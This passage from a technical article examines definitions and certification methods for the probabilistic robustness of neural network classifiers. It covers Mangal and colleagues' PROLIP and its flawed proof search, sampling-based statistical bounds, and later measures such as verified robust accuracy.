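The bound for the large CIFAR-10 classifier is too loose to be useful, since it would allow a change of 0.01 in the image to shift the scores by about eight trillion. Mangal and colleagues report that their bounds are comparable to those from other leading methods of the time, so the general difficulty of bounding the Lipschitz constants of deep networks probably explains much of the looseness.

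The tests measured running time, and none checked probabilistic robustness itself. PROLIP took longer on larger boxes for the MNIST and small CIFAR-10 classifiers, because larger boxes left more ReLUs undecided. Box size made little difference for the large classifier, because the convolutional layers took most of the time. PROLIP wrote out one of these layers as a matrix with 131,072 rows and columns, which would fill about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Most of the entries are zero, and Mangal and colleagues suggest storing only the nonzero ones and using graphics processors.

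### Why the proof search stalls

PROLIP analyses one box, but the property concerns the whole distribution, so Mangal and colleagues sketched a search that would run PROLIP on box after box. If a box has d ≤ δ, the search adds its pair probability to a counter for close pairs. If the box also has k_U ≤ k, the search adds the same probability to a second counter, for close pairs that obey the bound. The search reports a proof when the second counter reaches 1 − ε, and stops without one after a set number of boxes.

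They left open how to choose the boxes, and Mangal later suggested that reinforcement learning might be used for this. The GitHub user ksarangmath published *prolip*, which contains code for analysing boxes and repeating the three experiments, but its documentation has no mention of proof search.

Better choices would not fix the search, which has the same fault as the naive method of 2019. It compares the probability that a pair is close and obeys the bound with 1 − ε, without first dividing by the probability that a pair is close. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this test is "overly strong". If only 20% of pairs are close, the counter can never reach 90%, even if the network obeys the bound for all of them.

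The problem is worse than their example suggests, because the search counts a pair only if both draws land in the same box. Suppose the boxes do not overlap (if they did, the search would count some pairs twice) and have probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on. Then the counter can reach at most

m₁² + m₂² + … ≤ max mᵢ · (m₁ + m₂ + …) ≤ max mᵢ

Reaching 1 − ε therefore requires a single box with at least that probability. A standard normal number lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.0797, so even the best-placed box of half-width 0.1 in 100 dimensions has probability 0.0797¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹⁰. A centred box with probability 0.99 needs a half-width of about 3.9, which is 3,900 times the size at which the MNIST bounds had already become global. The box would also have to satisfy d ≤ δ, so nearly all the images that g produces would have to lie within δ of one another. The search can't succeed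 for any generator whose images vary more than that.

The sketch also divides one counter by the other, but this ratio would not give a valid test. In the ramp network example with uniform inputs, the interval from 0 to 1 can be cut into 100 boxes of width 0.01. Ignoring the endpoints, the bound holds in every box except the one containing the ramp, so the ratio is 99%. The true figure is 98.6%, so the search would wrongly certify the network at ε = 0.01. The ratio is too high because it leaves out pairs of inputs that lie in neighbouring boxes, including some with one input on the ramp and one beside it.

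A valid test would divide by the probability of all close pairs, or by an upper bound on it, which PROLIP does not compute. Even then, about half the close pairs in this example lie in two different boxes, so the search would prove the bound for only the other half. With 100 uniform inputs, and closeness measured by the largest change in any input, only about one close pair in 2¹⁰⁰ would share a box.

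One could instead analyse pairs of boxes together. This might work for a generator with two random numbers, because 1,600 boxes of half-width 0.1 cover the range from −4 to 4 for both numbers. With 100 random numbers, it would take roughly 10¹³⁰ boxes of that size to cover most of the distribution.

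## How it relates to later statistical guarantees

With PROLIP, Mangal and colleagues wanted certainty but could not get it for a whole distribution. Most other researchers who treat robustness as a probability accept less than certainty. They run the network on random inputs and count the failures. They differ in what they draw at random (a pair of inputs, a single input or a perturbation), in whether their claim covers one input or all of D, and in what they count as a failure. The result may be a proof, a confidence bound or just an estimate.

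### What random tests can guarantee

If a network's true failure rate is ε or higher, the probability that it passes n independent random tests without a failure is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 0.0495 for ε = 0.01 and n = 299. So 299 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that the procedure would pass a network with a failure rate of 1% or more at most 5% of the time. In general, supporting a failure rate below ε at the same confidence level takes about 3/ε tests without a failure, or about 3 million for a rate below one in a million.

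This calculation does not depend on the input dimension or the number of ReLUs, which affect only how long each run takes. That is a large advantage over methods that need more computation as the number of polyhedra or boxes grows.

A network can be probabilistically robust and still fail such a test. The ramp network in the worked example violates the bound on 1.4% of close pairs, so it is robust at ε = 0.02. It takes 149 tests without a failure to support that ε, but that would happen only 12% of the time with this network. Running more tests and allowing some failures works better. For example, 42 failures in 3,000 tests would support ε = 0.02, because a network with a 2% failure rate would have 42 or fewer failures only about 1% of the time.

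This calculation is called an exact binomial test. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend it over a common approximation, which they consider unreliable for small samples. Their example does not support this point. With 2 failures in 30 tests, the approximation puts the failure rate above 1.5%, and they count this as wrongly clearing the network at a limit of 1%. But an estimate above the limit counts against the network.

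A run of n tests without a failure also gives little evidence about failures much rarer than 1/n. Corina Păsăreanu objected in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs, so she turned to symbolic analysis. A confidence bound answers this objection only if the tester chooses a small enough ε and runs enough tests.

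Each test of probabilistic robustness in Mangal's sense also needs a close pair of inputs drawn from D. In the ramp example, about 2% of pairs are close, so getting 299 close pairs would take roughly 15,000 draws. With many dimensions, close pairs are so rare that such tests are impractical. Most of the notions below avoid this problem by drawing one input and then creating a neighbour for it.

### Random changes to one input

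Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, made their proposal public in November 2018, before the ICSE paper appeared. They measure

Pr_{x ∼ p} ( s(x) ≥ 0 )

where p is a distribution of inputs and s(x) says how badly the network does at x. For a classifier, s(x) might be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so it reaches zero when the answer is about to change. In their image experiments, p is uniform over all images δ-close to one photograph. The measure then gives the share of the neighbourhood that fools the network, where local robustness gives only a yes or no.

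This share can be tiny, so Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, a method that physicists developed for rare events. It starts with, say, 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest s. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy at random without letting s fall below the level already reached. It repeats these steps until s reaches zero. If this takes nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The rounds would never end if no failure existed, so the user sets a probability below which the method stops and reports zero.

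Their clearest test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier formal analysis had shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others. Plain sampling missed the 8 rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples per property, and took about three minutes, while splitting typically took three seconds.

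A violation found in this way is a definite counterexample. When the method finds none, the result is only an estimate with no confidence level. Its accuracy depends on how well the random moves explore the space. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the stopping probability at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, far below what plain sampling could check. They warn that the method may be unsuitable against an effective attacker.

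Mangal and colleagues do not discuss Webb and colleagues' work in their 2019 ICSE paper, and the two proposals seem to have arisen independently. The ICSE paper's algorithm uses importance sampling, which Webb and colleagues reject because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions. They use multi-level splitting instead, which requires only the ability to run the network and no polyhedra. They applied it to an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, and each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

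Formally, Mangal's probability is a special case of Webb's in which the input is a pair (x, x′), p is the distribution of close pairs, and s is ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − k · ‖x′ − x‖. The two differ only on pairs that meet the bound exactly. This suggests a checker that neither group described. It would use splitting to estimate the probability that a pair is close and the probability that a pair is close and violates the bound, then divide the second by the first. With a generative model, the random moves could be made on the normally distributed numbers z, whose density is known, so the unknown density of the images would not matter. In principle this avoids both the exponential number of polyhedra and the missing division, although the result would still describe pairs that almost never occur.

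### From one input to the whole distribution

Like local robustness, a measure centred on one photograph gives no information about how the network behaves on others. The natural remedy is to average the measure over many photographs drawn from D.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, do this separately for each label. They measure the probability that randomly perturbing a random image with that label changes the network's score for the label by less than a fixed tolerance. Like the 2019 definition, this compares scores and applies beyond single inputs, but the second input is artificial and the tolerance does not shrink with the distance between the inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 100 images per label, the results ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane images all showed one type of airliner, which makes that category easier.

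Levy and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by t or more, in either direction, with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). With 100 images and their margin of t = 0.05, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They report far smaller values, below 0.2% for every label, because they replace the range from 0 to 1 with five standard deviations on either side of the observed scores, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, they would need about 740 images per label for 95% confidence, which is feasible at under 21 minutes per 100 images. But the margin would still be more than ten times the difference between the best and worst labels, so the results would not show which label is more robust.

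Alexander Robey and colleagues set a limit for each input instead of averaging across inputs. In Mu and Lim's restatement of their definition, a classifier is probabilistically robust at an input if at most a share κ of the perturbations within distance δ lead to a wrong label. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes this as a balance between average and worst-case performance. The definition is mainly a goal for training, and the group's method minimises the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst perturbations. If the average over the worst tenth, for example, is below some level, at most a tenth of the perturbations can have a loss above that level.

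Mu and Lim object that Robey and colleagues judge each image from only 100 perturbations. The objection is fair when κ is small, since a classifier that fails on exactly 1% of perturbations will pass all 100 tests 37% of the time. Mu and Lim also dislike having to choose κ, because different choices make results hard to compare. They propose tower robustness, the probability that a classifier correctly labels an image drawn from D and then perturbed at random, which is ordinary accuracy on noisy images.

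Their lower bound on tower robustness brings κ back, together with the error rate α of the test on each image. If a share P of images pass, the bound is

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α)

With κ = α = 0.1, the bound would be only 74% even for a classifier that passed on every image. With both at 0.01, it would be 97%. A simpler bound, which doesn't involve κ or α, comes from perturbing each of 10,000 test images once and measuring the fraction classified correctly. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true tower robustness is at most 1.2 percentage points below that fraction, with 95% confidence.

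On CIFAR-10, Mu and Lim obtained their highest lower bound, over 90.6%, for Robey's training method, against slightly more than 80% for adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations. But in *PRBench*, which covers 13 training methods and 229 models, adversarial training in most cases improved robustness to random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose, though with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Mu and Lim compared only six models on two datasets, so *PRBench* is the stronger evidence. If its finding is right, someone who accepts Mangal's case for a probabilistic standard may still do best to use adversarial training.

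### When nobody knows the noise

All these measures require someone to specify how perturbations arise, much as the 2019 definition requires D. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues search a family of noise distributions for the most damaging one. They prove that the resulting robustness lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any one distribution in the family. If the family contains every distribution, including those that always pick the same perturbation, the resulting robustness equals worst-case robustness, because a distribution can then put all its probability on an adversarial example.

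The choice of noise greatly affects how often a classifier keeps its correct answer. One CIFAR-10 classifier did so 97.2% of the time under uniform noise with δ = 16/255 and 95.3% of the time under Gaussian noise, but only 76.3% under the most damaging distribution the search found and 0% under a standard set of attacks.

Wang and colleagues' search did not always find the minimum, although they call their estimate conservative. Noise that may depend on the image includes fixed noise as a special case, so its minimum should be no higher. In their tests with seven noise components, the search returned 84.2% for noise that depended on the image and 73.3% for noise that did not, so the first figure is at least 10.9 points too high. Their work is still a step towards the certificate for a family of distributions that Mangal's dissertation left to future work, but it varies only the noise, and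 the photographs still come from one fixed D.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use Webb's measure as a training goal and prove a lower bound on it. They state the bound in terms of the difference between two distributions, but it amounts to saying that the probability of failure under random noise is at most the average loss under that noise divided by the smallest loss a misclassified input can have. With the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its true label gets a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.007 would therefore keep the failure rate to about 1%. One must still estimate the average loss from samples, and a few confident mistakes can make the bound very loose.

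Few of these researchers drew on the ICSE paper. Levy and colleagues cite it for the concept of global robustness. They also list it among statistical approaches to local robustness, although it defines a global property. Mu and Lim do not cite it. Wang and colleagues name Webb's study as the first to formally define and evaluate probabilistic robustness. They omit Mangal, Nori and Orso from their list of work on the subject, and *PRBench* does too. Zhang and colleagues take their definition from Webb. In this literature, "probabilistic robustness" therefore means that a classifier probably withstands a random perturbation, which differs from the property that Mangal and colleagues introduced under that name.

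### Random inputs and worst-case changes

Mangal himself returned to worst-case perturbations. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, ask what local robustness proofs at individual inputs reveal about a network's behaviour over all of D. Their answer uses verified robust accuracy,

VRA(F, D) = Pr_{x ∼ D} ( F(x) = F\*(x), and a proof shows that F is locally robust at x )

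where F(x) is the label that the classifier gives and F\*(x) is the true label. They prove that no attacker who moves inputs by at most δ can push the classifier's accuracy below VRA(F, D). The attacker may treat every input differently and may act at random.

The proof assumes that moving an input from D by at most δ never changes its true label. If an input x counts towards VRA, the classifier is right at x, and the local robustness proof guarantees that it gives the same answer at every point the attacker can reach. The true label is also the same at those points, so the classifier is still right after the attack. Every input that counts towards VRA therefore also counts towards accuracy under attack, and other inputs may too.

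Mangal and colleagues also assume that possible inputs with different true labels are at least 2δ apart. This assumption is redundant for ordinary vectors, because two such inputs less than 2δ apart would have a midpoint within δ of both, and the midpoint cannot have two true labels.

The assumption can fail in practice. Leino and colleagues certified digits at δ = 1.58, but two MNIST images of different digits are only 3.03 apart, which is less than 2δ = 3.16. An attacker could turn either image into their midpoint. The same proof still works for all other inputs, so if the assumption fails for a share η of inputs, accuracy under attack is at least VRA − η.

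Nobody can measure verified robust accuracy (VRA) over all of D, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on it from test data. Leino and colleagues' model had a VRA of 63% on the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. With 95% confidence, its VRA over D is therefore at least 61.8%, and its accuracy under any attack within δ is at least 61.8% − η. These bounds hold only if the test images are a fair sample of D and nobody used them to choose the model.

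The theorem answers the 2019 objection that local robustness is too weak. Proofs of local robustness at inputs sampled randomly from D support a claim about all of D, which justifies the suggestion Katz and colleagues made in 2017. The theorem does not answer the objection that local robustness is too strong, since one improbable neighbour can still make an input count as non-robust.

Neither property implies the other. A network that always gives the same output meets the 2019 definition at ε = 0, but its VRA is at most 10% when classifying ten equally common digits. Conversely, a classifier with a high VRA can have outputs that often violate the Lipschitz bound without changing the predicted label.

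The table sets the notions side by side.

| Work | Drawn at random | Claim covers | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangal and colleagues, 2019 | A close pair | All of D | Outputs differ by more than k times the distance | Estimate (planned) |
| Webb and colleagues | Usually a perturbation | Usually one input | Usually a changed label | Estimate |
| Levy and colleagues | An image and a perturbation | All images of one kind | Score changes beyond a tolerance | Confidence bound, if scores are normal |
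| Robey | An image and a perturbation | One input, averaged in training | More than a share κ of perturbations give a wrong label | Estimate |
| Mu and Lim | An image and a perturbation | All of D | Wrong label | Confidence bound |
| Wang and colleagues | An image and the most damaging noise found | All of D | Wrong label | Estimate |
| Mangal and colleagues, 2023 | An image | All of D | Wrong label, or no proof of local robustness | Proof per image, confidence bound for D |

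Measuring verified robust accuracy requires attempting to prove local robustness at every test image. Mangal and colleagues report that, even on a small network, leading methods for analysing networks after training could take five minutes per image and still leave a fifth of the images undecided. They therefore see certification as useful mainly for networks trained with certification in mind.

In *Research Statement*, written while he was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, Mangal still presents probabilistic Lipschitzness as a global counterpart to local robustness. He also credits the 2023 paper with clarifying what local robustness means for global behaviour. The two notions are complementary because probabilistic Lipschitzness concerns natural pairs of inputs, while local robustness concerns attacks on natural inputs. But if the aim is simply a claim about all of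 D, verified robust accuracy provides one, and researchers can already measure it.

The statement also describes work in which Mangal accepts statistical evidence about whole systems. One example is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer aircraft along taxiways. He and his colleagues replaced its vision network with a table of how often the network mistakes one situation for another, estimated from representative data. They then used standard tools to calculate the probability that the system stays safe. Because the table comes from samples, Mangal explored adding confidence intervals. Local robustness checks serve as guards while the system runs.
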